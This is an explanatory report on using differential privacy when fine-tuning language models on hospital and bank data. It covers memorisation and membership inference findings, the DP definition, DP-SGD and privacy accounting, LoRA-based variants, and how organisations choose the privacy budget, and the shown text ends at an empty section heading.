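# Differential privacy in healthcare and finance AI: why it is hard to adopt and what expertise it takes to tune

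## What differential privacy promises and what other privacy technologies leave open

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can influence the result of a computation. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, describes a trusted server that answers questions about a confidential database and adds random noise to each true answer. In machine learning, the same guarantee can apply to an entire trained model. DP is one of several privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), technical methods that let organisations use data while limiting what becomes known about the people in it.

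A hospital that wants a language model to suggest diagnoses from admission notes, or a bank that wants one to sort customers' letters, can fine-tune an existing model instead of building one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on an organisation's own data. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs fit those records better, and some of what the model learns is specific to individual patients or customers.

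### How a fine-tuned model leaks its records

The most obvious way a model leaks private data is by repeating text it memorised in training. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first diagnosis on test patients from 48.6% to 54.8%. But when given stretches of the training records to continue, the model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that US health privacy law covers. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source notes and found 98 sensitive passages outside the standard definition of protected health information, such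 as histories of substance use, and 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed.

These counts may overstate the risk to patients, because the researchers deliberately left in identifiers that many hospitals would remove first, and a leaked name may belong to the doctor who signed the report. But the 30 missed identifiers suggest that removal software would still leave some behind. Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem either. In a second model, Med-Llama-3, copying had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy didn't peak until the seventh.

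A fine-tuned language model can leak personal details from its training text even when its task, such as sorting a bank's letters into categories, doesn't call for them in the output. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using a synthetic financial dataset of about 30,000 texts and 26,306 German discharge summaries. On the financial data, fine-tuning increased the leakage of every type of personal detail they checked. The effect was milder on the hospital data. Given the true text before a name plus the name's first letter, a small Llama model made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and 91 after, but each set covered only 15 distinct names. How often a name occurred in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, so a hospital could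 not easily tell in advance whose name was at risk.

A model that never reproduces its training data can still reveal who was in it. In a membership inference attack, someone who holds a particular record tries to work out whether the model trained on it. Attackers usually look at the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, which tends to be lower for training records than for comparable records from elsewhere. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. A text that both models predict well may just be easy to predict, but one that only the fine-tuned model predicts well probably came from the private data.

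The targeted models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Some earlier work had judged LoRA safe from such attacks. Against a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the attack reached an AUC of 0.775. This means that, given one training record and one outside record, it would pick out the training record 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker in this experiment had a full copy of the model, which a hospital offering only a chat window would not provide.

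An average like this can hide a few people whom the attack identifies with near certainty. Researchers therefore measure the share of members an attack correctly identifies while almost never mislabeling a non-member. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) also uses this measure. The hospital and the bank are exposed because they fine-tune their models. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), attacks on large pre-trained models often fail, but fine-tuning uses far less data, often over several passes, which leaves a much stronger signal.

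Knowing that someone is in a dataset reveals a sensitive trait if everyone in it shares that trait. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where being in the data is itself damaging. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) accepts this for settings such as addiction treatment but objects to broader claims. It argues that if an attacker knows only a few facts about the target, someone else may share them. The attacker can be certain only when the dataset covers a whole population, and then membership reveals nothing new. This objection is weaker when the attacker already has something distinctive, such as a complete letter.

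### The definition

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, present differential privacy as a promise from a data holder to a person: taking part in a study will not affect you, whatever other studies or datasets exist. The formal version is weaker than "will not affect", and it puts a number on the difference. Let A be a randomised procedure, such as a fine-tuning run with noise in it. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ by exactly one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

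P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains the admission note of a patient called Anna and D′ does not. S could be the set of all models that complete Anna's name with her diagnosis. Training could produce such a model even without her note, by luck or because the diagnosis is common. With the note included, the probability of getting such a model is at most e^ε times what it would be without the note, plus δ. Because this bound holds for any S, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

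The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), works on an exponential scale. The factor e^ε is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually more noise, but which values are good enough is disputed.

The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes in which the ε bound may fail. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) explains that δ has to be tiny because a procedure that picks one person at random out of n and publishes that person's whole record can satisfy the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. With 10,000 patients, δ should be far below 1 in 10,000. At δ = 0.00001, the worst case is an expected 0.1 exposed patients across the dataset.

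People are often surprised that differential privacy protects them from the consequences of being in the data, but not from what the data show about people like them. Dwork and Roth imagine a study that finds smoking causes cancer, leading an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, but this does not breach differential privacy because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record.

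### Two coins and a sensitive question

ε is easiest to grasp in randomised response, a survey method from 1965 that Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, uses as an illustration. Suppose a bank asks customers whether they have ever hidden a debt. Each customer flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth.

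A customer who has hidden a debt says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. One who has not says yes with probability 1/4. A yes is therefore three times as likely from the first customer as from the second, and a no is three times as likely from the second. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. (The neighbouring datasets here differ in one person's answer, since nobody joins or leaves the survey.)

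With a factor of 3, if the bank thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance a customer had hidden a debt, a yes raises that to 25%. The customer can still plausibly say that the yes came from the coin. The bank can also still estimate how many customers have hidden a debt. If 200 of 1,000 have, about 350 will say yes. Subtracting the 25% that the coins produce from this 35% and doubling the remainder gives 20%. The estimate is less accurate than one from direct answers, because the coins alone add a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 customers and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

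The meaning of a given ε also depends on how many outputs are possible. Cyffers extends the survey from two answers to a choice among 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. Reporting the true one with probability 3/4, as in the two-coin survey, would require an ε of about 9.3.

The same arithmetic limits membership inference. As Cyffers explains, the share of members an attack correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus δ. At ε = ln 3, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 3% of members. At ε = 8, the limit rules out almost nothing. This is a worst-case limit, and actual attacks may identify far fewer members.

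### Repeated use, and who counts as one record

If the bank repeats the survey with fresh coins, two yeses are nine times as likely from a customer who has hidden a debt as from one who hasn't, and the 10% suspicion rises to 50%. The total privacy budget, ε, has doubled from 1.1 to 2.2. Under this property, called composition, each further computation on the same data adds to the total ε, which can still be calculated. Training takes many small steps, so simple addition would give a total too large to be useful, but Dwork and Roth proved a tighter bound. For 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each, addition gives a total of 10, while their theorem gives about 1.6 but requires allowing a δ of 0.00001.

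Further processing of a differentially private output does not weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that nobody goes back to the original records. A bank can copy a model trained with differential privacy, put it in an app and answer a million queries with it at the same ε. This immunity to post-processing sets differential privacy apart from older methods such as k-anonymity, which makes each published record look like at least k − 1 others. Cyffers points out that applying k-anonymity twice to the same dataset can single people out again.

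The definition leaves open what counts as a "record", and hospitals and banks can easily choose the wrong unit of privacy. A patient may have 20 notes and a customer thousands of transactions. If a hospital protects each note at ε = 0.5, the guarantee for that patient weakens to 20 × 0.5 = 10, which allows the patient's notes to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. Protecting all of a patient's notes together at ε = 0.5 requires more noise. Karmitsa and colleagues add that some definitions compare datasets in which one record replaces another, which makes the same ε roughly twice as strong a guarantee. An ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit of privacy and how the compared datasets differ.

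### What the other technologies protect

*Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 87 studies of privacy-enhancing technologies in biomedicine and concluded that no single technology offers complete protection.

| Technology | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Names and other direct identifiers, by removing them | Remaining details that single a person out |
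| Synthetic data | Real records, by releasing artificial ones with similar patterns | Rare records that the generator has copied closely |
| Federated learning | Raw records, which stay at each institution while model updates travel | The updates and the finished model |
| Secure aggregation | Each institution's update, since the server sees only the sum | The sum and the finished model |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data during computation, which runs on encrypted values | Whatever the decrypted result reveals |
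| Trusted execution environment | Data during processing, inside a sealed-off part of a processor | Whatever result leaves it |
| Differential privacy | Each person's influence on the result | Raw data, from whoever runs the training |

De-identification has the longest record of failure. Cyffers cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census. Releasing only totals can also expose individuals. In Dwork and Roth's example, someone asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

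The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* classes homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments as input privacy technologies, and differential privacy and synthetic data as output privacy technologies. Input privacy concerns who can see the data during computation, and output privacy concerns what an adversary can learn from the result. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), from a joint series with the US standards agency NIST, warns that trained models remain vulnerable "even when the training process is completely protected". Synthetic data does not always protect output privacy. Ay and colleagues cite evaluations in which attackers could still use it to infer whether a particular record was in the original data.

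Even when institutions keep their data local, a model they train together can leak it. *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated five institutions that fine-tuned a shared model on Chinese legal documents without exchanging the documents. One participant followed the protocol, then queried the finished model with phrases that precede personal details in its own files. It recovered up to 56.6% of the details that only another participant held. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most exposed. The figure probably overstates the harm, because it counts a birthday as recovered when any output begins with it, whether or not the attacker could tell whose birthday it was.

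Encryption has the same problem. In secure multiparty computation, several hospitals can train a model on randomised fragments of their data that reveal nothing separately. Ay and colleagues note that this protection no longer covers the model once training ends. Encrypting the queries to a finished model does not help either. *SIGuard* (Security Boulevard, 2026), the abstract of a security conference paper, explains that users must still receive readable predictions and can run membership inference on them.

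A group of hospitals may well need both secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's updates from the server, and differential privacy, which limits what the shared model reveals about any patient. For a fine-tuned model, differential privacy usually adds noise during the training steps, through a method called DP-SGD.

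## How a language model is fine-tuned with differential privacy

Ordinary fine-tuning uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The software takes a batch of training records, measures the model's loss on them, and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each trainable parameter moved. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) also limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients. *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), traces the idea to 2013 work on linear classifiers and credits Abadi and colleagues with the 2016 version for deep learning.

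### The algorithm

Suppose a hospital has N records and wants batches of about B records. Let θ be the trainable parameters, ℓ the loss and xᵢ the i-th record. Training repeats steps 1 to 6 for T iterations, and step 7 gives the privacy guarantee.

1. Draw a random batch. Each record enters it independently with probability q = B/N.
2. For every record in the batch, compute a separate gradient: gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ).
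3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds the clipping bound C, shrink it to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate: G = Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I). The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Average: g̃ = G/B.
6. Update the model: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·g̃, where η is the learning rate.
7. After T steps, the privacy accountant computes the total ε from q, σ, T and δ.

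Clipping ensures that adding or removing Anna's note changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without it, an unusual admission note could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. At σ = 1, the noise along the direction of her gradient is typically as large as the maximum change her note could cause. The average of 1,000 gradients is still useful for training because the gradients point partly in the same direction and the noise is added only once, to their sum.

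Since the noise grows in proportion to C, the privacy guarantee depends on σ, not C. Some papers report only the product σC as their noise figure, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn readers to separate the two before computing ε.

The random sampling in step 1 also protects people. At q = 0.02, Anna's note is absent from 98% of the steps, and an attacker who doesn't know which batches contained it learns less from each one. This effect, called privacy amplification by sampling, depends on how the software forms the batches. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) notes that shuffling the records and taking batches from them in order, as ordinary training usually does, gives a different guarantee.

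Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the size of each update using a running record of past gradients. Bu and colleagues show that this adjustment uses no extra privacy budget. Adam works only from gradients that already contain the noise, so its calculations are post-processing.

### What the accountant computes

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) uses the term "privacy accountant" for any method of calculating or bounding how much privacy is lost over all the training steps. Training typically takes between 1,000 and 300,000 steps (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021, *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*). Modern accountants start from the privacy loss, which for a given output is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is with a person's record than without it. Because the noise is random, the privacy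 loss is random too, and the accountant has to calculate how its distribution builds up over all the steps.

Three kinds are in common use. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced along with their version of DP-SGD and which now belongs to a framework called Rényi differential privacy (RDP), gives an upper bound on ε. The PRV accountant of Gopi and colleagues adds up the privacy losses numerically and returns an upper and a lower bound that nearly coincide. The Gaussian accountant replaces the whole calculation with a short formula, which Bu and colleagues derived from a version of the central limit theorem:

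μ = q·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

The number μ has a concrete meaning. Imagine two bell curves with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at μ. Working out from the model whether Anna's note was in the training data is about as hard as working out from a single draw which of the two curves it came from. At μ = 0.5 the curves overlap so much that one draw says little. To get from μ to the more familiar ε, the software solves

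δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

for ε, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve.

A tighter accountant gives a lower ε for the same model without changing how private the model actually is. The organisation can use the difference to add less noise or train for longer. Gopi and colleagues give the example of an improvement from ε = 2 to ε = 1, which can allow four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget. The calculation also assumes that an attacker sees every noisy update during training, so a hospital that releases only the finished model may leak less than its ε allows.

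### The same noise in a hospital and a clinic

A hospital with 50,000 records might train with batches of 1,000 for ten passes over the data, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Then q = 1,000/50,000 = 0.02, and ten passes take T = 500 steps. Since e − 1 is about 1.718, μ = 0.02 × √(500 × 1.718), or about 0.59. This converts to an ε of about 2.4.

A small clinic with 500 records copies the hospital's noise multiplier, δ and ten passes, but uses batches of 100. This gives q = 0.2 and T = 50, so μ = 0.2 × √(50 × 1.718), or about 1.85, and ε is about 9. Ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 8,000 at the clinic, compared with about 11 at the hospital, so the clinic has almost no formal privacy guarantee.

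Each record takes part in about ten steps in both places, but the clinic has fewer other records to hide it among. With the number of passes fixed, μ grows with the square root of q, and a small dataset forces a choice between a large q and tiny batches. The clinic could get back to ε = 2.4 with batches of 10, which restore q to 0.02. But the noise on the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B, so it would then be C/10, a hundred times the hospital's C/1,000. Or the clinic could keep batches of 100 and raise σ to about 2.5, which makes the noise on the average 25 times the hospital's. Either way, it would lose accuracy to get a guarantee that the hospital gets with much less noise. Copying another organisation's noise setting therefore doesn't ensure the same privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest asking how much data and computation a model needs for reasonable privacy and accuracy,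 rather than whether differential privacy will work for it.

These values of ε are approximate, and the formula's error makes privacy look stronger than it is. Gopi and colleagues found that the Gaussian accountant can significantly understate the true ε, while the RDP accountant overstates it. In Bu and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, a run with μ = 0.57, close to the hospital's value, had an ε of 2.32 by their formula and 3.01 by the moments accountant. For a run with μ = 2.00, the figures were 9.98 and 13.27. The approximation improves as the number of steps grows, so the clinic's figure, from only 50 steps, is less reliable than the hospital's. The formula is useful for seeing how the settings interact, but a hospital that publishes an ε should compute it with a PRV or RDP accountant. Researchers still use the Gaussian accountant for new methods, as in *Efficient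 Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Even an exact accountant calculates ε for the procedure specified, which may differ from the one actually run. *JUMP* (2026), a study of membership inference against fine-tuned language models, used fixed-size batches with an accountant designed for batches of randomly varying size. The paper describes its ε values as accountant outputs rather than a certified guarantee.

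### What someone has to set

| Setting | What it controls | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Total privacy budget | Sets its strength |
| δ | Allowance for failure of the ε bound | Sets its strength |
| Unit of privacy | What counts as one record when clipping | Determines whom ε protects |
| Batch size B | Share of the data in each step | Changes ε if σ stays the same |
| Number of steps T | Length of training | Changes ε if σ stays the same |
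| Clipping bound C | Maximum length of one gradient | None, only accuracy |
| Learning rate η | Size of each update | None, only accuracy |
| LoRA rank r | Number of trainable parameters | None in standard accounting, only accuracy and cost |

The table omits the noise multiplier, σ, because people rarely choose it directly. They choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and the software finds the smallest σ that fits. With ε and δ fixed this way, a longer run adds more noise to every step, which affects accuracy but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The word "none" in the table assumes a single run with values fixed in advance. Trying many values on the private records also uses up privacy budget, and finding good values while using little of that budget requires separate methods.

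The choice of privacy unit can greatly change the noise in the average gradient without changing ε. If the hospital's 50,000 records are notes from 2,500 patients with 20 notes each, protecting patients means sampling patients and clipping the combined gradient of each patient's notes. A batch of 1,000 notes then contains only 50 patients. With q still at 0.02, ε is still about 2.4 and now applies to the whole patient, but the noise is 20 times larger than when protecting individual notes because the average is taken over 50 patients instead of 1,000 notes.

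The table's entry for LoRA rank needs a qualification. The standard result, stated as a theorem in *DP-SAPF* (2026), is that training all parameters and training only LoRA's give the same (ε, δ) if the clipping bound, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) argues that this can be too pessimistic, because the low rank can itself lower ε at a fixed noise multiplier. It also shows that LoRA is not, in general, private without added noise, although some researchers had conjectured that it might be. In one case, membership inference succeeds almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.99).

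*JUMP* shows the effect of changing ε while nearly everything else stays fixed. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on scientific text with the same LoRA adapter, clipping bound and δ, and varied only the noise needed for each budget. They measured perplexity on unseen text, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity was 4.7 without differential privacy, 7.1 at ε = 20, 7.9 at ε = 10 and 18.7 at ε = 1. The membership attack did little better than chance at all three budgets, even at ε = 20, where the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. Lowering ε from 20 to 1 therefore made the model much less accurate with no visible gain in protection against this attack, though a stronger attack might reveal a difference.

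### Memory, computation and what LoRA saves

Ordinary training computes a batch's total gradient in one large matrix operation, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast, without producing a gradient for each record. DP-SGD must measure the length of each record's gradient before adding them up. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient at two bytes per number takes 16 GB, so a batch of 1,000 would need 16,000 GB, hundreds of times the memory of one data-centre GPU. The software can instead process one record at a time and keep only the running sum, but this loses most of the GPU's parallel speed. Ponomareva and colleagues say that computing per-record gradients is the slowest part of DP-SGD.

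Much of this overhead is avoidable. Clipping requires only the length of each record's gradient, which a technique called ghost clipping computes from quantities that training already produces. The software makes one backward pass to find the lengths, scales down the loss of each record whose gradient is too long, and makes a second backward pass to get the clipped sum. According to *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026), the naive method needs extra memory proportional to the batch size, the number of layers and the square of their width, while ghost clipping needs extra memory proportional only to the batch size, at least for simple layers. A later refinement, book-keeping, needs only one backward pass, and *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as almost as fast and memory-efficient as ordinary training.

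*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that these shortcuts usually assume the lengths can be computed separately for each group of parameters and then combined. That assumption fails for models that reuse the same weights at their input and output.

Large batches also increase the computation needed. The noise is added once per step regardless of batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it. If the hospital moved from batches of 1,000 to 4,000 and kept ε at 2.4, it would have to raise σ from 1 to about 1.7, but the noise on the averaged gradient would still fall by more than half. Ten passes would then give it 125 updates instead of 500, so it would probably want to train for longer, which takes more computation and again more noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also links the usefulness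 of DP-SGD for language models to very large batches. Even with LoRA, each of its private models took about 24 hours to train on one A100, a widely used data-centre GPU. A hospital's research group could manage that, at least for a single run.

Not all researchers agree that private training has to be much slower. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) argues that, with good parallel software, clipping and noise add only a little computation to each step. This applies only to the work per step, and private training still needs big batches.

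LoRA shrinks the gradient by training far fewer numbers. It adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to each frozen weight matrix W₀, so that W = W₀ + AB^⊤. A and B have r columns each, where r is called the rank. In GPT-2, a small older model, one attention matrix has 768 × 2,304 entries, or about 1.8 million. At rank 2, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead. Across a whole model the reduction is often about a hundredfold, which would bring the 16 GB gradient down to about 160 MB. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which privately trains a medical dialogue model, lists lower memory use, less computation per step and room for larger batches among its reasons for choosing LoRA. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other options, including training only the model's last layer or a "soft prompt", a set of trainable numbers placed before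 the user's text.

### Does training fewer parameters improve accuracy?

Training fewer parameters should also reduce the harm from the noise. DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable parameter, so the length of the noise vector is about σC times the square root of the number of trainable parameters. That length is about 11,000σC when training all 124 million parameters of GPT-2, and about 700σC when training a LoRA adapter with 500,000 parameters. In both cases, each record can add at most C to the useful part of the gradient.

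LoRA does not reliably beat full fine-tuning under differential privacy. Kunwar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, a public collection of corporate correspondence. At ε = 5, full fine-tuning reached a perplexity of 24.9, better than LoRA's 26.4, and it was also ahead at the three stricter privacy budgets. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, compared the two methods on four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. With RoBERTa-large at ε = 5, their average accuracies were nearly equal, at 74.9% and 74.8%. With OPT-350M, another small model, LoRA was more than six points worse. An adapter that is too small to learn the task well gains little from having less noise added, so LoRA's main advantage is that it uses less memory.

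Several groups have therefore tried to improve on plain LoRA. *PRISM* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses two problems with adding noise to A and B separately. The first is that the effect of the noise depends on how the matrices are scaled. Doubling every entry of A and halving every entry of B leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged. But the noise on B is multiplied by A, so its effect on the model doubles, while the effect of the noise on A halves. More extreme rescaling can make the total distortion arbitrarily large without changing the model or ε. The second problem is an extra term in which the two noises multiply each other. PRISM avoids both problems by clipping the combined update and adding noise to that instead.

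Wang and Zhang tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, over 12 language and arithmetic tasks. At ε = 6, ordinary private LoRA with AdamW averaged 0.641 and PRISM 0.690, compared with 0.752 for LoRA with AdamW and no privacy. PRISM therefore recovered a little under half of the drop in score caused by adding privacy. At ε = 3 it still averaged 0.680. LoRA+, a simpler existing method that gives A and B different learning rates, achieved much of the same gain, averaging 0.674 at ε = 6. PRISM took twice as long per step but used almost the same amount of memory. Rank had little effect on PRISM's average, which stayed between 0.682 and 0.690 at ranks 8, 16 and 32.

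Kunwar and colleagues shrink the adapter further with a tensor train, which replaces LoRA's two matrices with a chain of very small blocks of numbers. For the GPT-2 matrix above, a rank-2 chain has 324 trainable numbers, while LoRA has 6,144. On the Enron emails, the tensor train lowered perplexity from LoRA's 29.3 to 27.5 at ε = 0.5 and from 26.4 to 25.0 at ε = 5. These gains are small compared with how much privacy raises perplexity, since LoRA reached 18.8 without noise. The tensor train reached 20.1 without noise, so it did better than LoRA only when noise was added.

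They also report that the tensor train leaks less than LoRA. As ε increased from 0.5 to 5, the AUC of a membership attack rose from 52.5% to 58.4% for LoRA and only from 51.4% to 52.0% for the tensor train. But in those runs both methods had a perplexity of about 20.7 at every ε, and the researchers had already trained the model on similar emails before the private stage. That stage seems to have taught the models very little, which would leave them little to leak.

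Selective fine-tuning updates only some of the model's layers, without changing the form of the update. Choosing those layers by examining the private records uses some of the privacy budget. Sha and colleagues instead have a commercial language model generate generic texts, such as film reviews. They match each private record to the text most like it and add noise to the match counts, which limits the privacy loss from this step to ε = 0.3. They use the resulting synthetic dataset to test which layers can learn the task and still tolerate noise, then train only those layers on the real records.

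The experiments used only 1,024 training records, which makes them more relevant to a clinic than most. On RoBERTa-large at ε = 1, selective fine-tuning averaged 74.5%, compared with 73.0% for training all the parameters and 71.3% for LoRA. Training only the attention layers reached 73.5%, even without a selection procedure. At ε = 5, selective fine-tuning reached 76.1%, about a point better than full training or LoRA. Its largest improvement over the best alternative was 2.35 points, on OPT-350M at ε = 5.

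*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much bigger gains. The method finds the few dozen directions in which the parameters move most during a short training run, then adds noise only along those. With RoBERTa-base at ε = 4, it scored 93.2% on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, compared with 88.8% for private LoRA and 95.1% without privacy. However, accuracy depends on how the directions are found. When the researchers found them on the private data with noise, using ε = 3 for the search and ε = 1 for training, accuracy fell to 78.9%, well below private LoRA. Directions found on a different set of film reviews gave 90.1%. A hospital could therefore hope to gain a percentage point or two over private LoRA if it has a public dataset that closely resembles its own.

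Zheng and colleagues' comparison with full fine-tuning is less informative. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, private full fine-tuning scored 33.5% at ε = 4, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. Sha and colleagues got 71.0% from full fine-tuning of the same model at ε = 5 with only 1,024 records, although their procedure included 300 preliminary steps without differential privacy. Zheng and colleagues used one learning rate, a clipping bound of 10 and batches of only 32 for all the private methods they compared against. Those settings may have contributed more to the low score than the number of parameters did.

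## How organisations choose the privacy budget

Before private training can start, someone has to choose a value for ε, because the definition of differential privacy does not supply one. If ε and δ are both 0, the model cannot depend on the records at all, so training is pointless. With no limit on ε, the model can produce outputs that would be impossible without one particular patient's note. In between, the guarantee weakens smoothly as ε rises. There is no value at which protection suddenly ends, so the organisation has to decide how much risk to take with other people's data, and for what benefit.

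### What ε allows an attacker to learn

One way to make ε concrete is to ask how far it lets an attacker's belief move. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna's admission note was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ignoring δ, studying the finished model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. A belief that starts at p can therefore rise to at most

e^ε · p / (1 + (e^ε − 1) · p)

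At ε = 7, a data release can multiply the odds that an attacker's suspicion about someone is correct by up to about 1,100. A suspicion of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, can therefore rise to odds of about 122 to 1, which is above 99%. Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines uses this case in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* to explain why values of ε above 5 look weak.

Another way is to limit the attack itself. Let a be the share of members that a membership inference attack correctly flags, and b the share of non-members it flags by mistake. The attack's advantage is a − b, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Differential privacy constrains both kinds of error, as Cyffers notes, so the limit on a from the coin survey has a counterpart for the records that the attack does not flag:

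a ≤ e^ε · b + δ

1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) + δ

Adding them and solving for a − b gives the largest possible advantage:

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε | A 10% suspicion can rise to | Largest membership advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.999 |

Even ε = 1 does not rule out an attack that flags 73% of members and only 27% of non-members. At δ = 0.00001, the extra term is too small to change these figures.

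Both columns describe the worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record in the dataset and have unlimited computing power. How much risk is acceptable depends on the dataset. A rise from 10% to 23% may not matter much in a flu study, but it could matter a great deal if everyone in the dataset attended an addiction clinic.

### The search for common practice

For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed practitioners who had implemented differential privacy about how they chose the privacy budget, ε. They found no clear consensus on how to choose it, or even on how to approach the question. They proposed an Epsilon Registry, where organisations would publicly describe the settings of their deployments so that others could compare and learn from them.

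The registry took about six years to appear. In the meantime, Desfontaines kept *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, whose main part includes only projects that publish their privacy parameters and unit of privacy. In 2024 Oblivious, an Irish data privacy company, built a first prototype, which *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes as a table of basic attributes with some teaching material. A Harvard team then redesigned it and filled its own prototype with 21 deployments. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) reports that much of this work went into the live version, announced in September 2025. Each entry can record the privacy parameters and the reasons for choosing them.

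The Harvard team also watched 16 practitioners use the prototype. When planning a new project, they looked for similar deployments, but some judged similarity by the size of the dataset and others by its subject. They rated deployments more highly when they had more details about them, which gives organisations a reason to publish details. But they expected that a new entry could attract regulators' attention, and worried that popular but poor choices might become standard.

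It is less certain who will officially host the registry. In *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft proposal to host it. In February 2026, Howarth's *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* gave approximate dates of April for a revised report and August for the launch of NIST's version. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes the hosting decision as pending, and the publication page for *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry* (Altman, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) lists only the September 2025 draft. NIST's version may therefore be behind schedule, though practitioners can already use the existing registry.

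### Copying an earlier deployment

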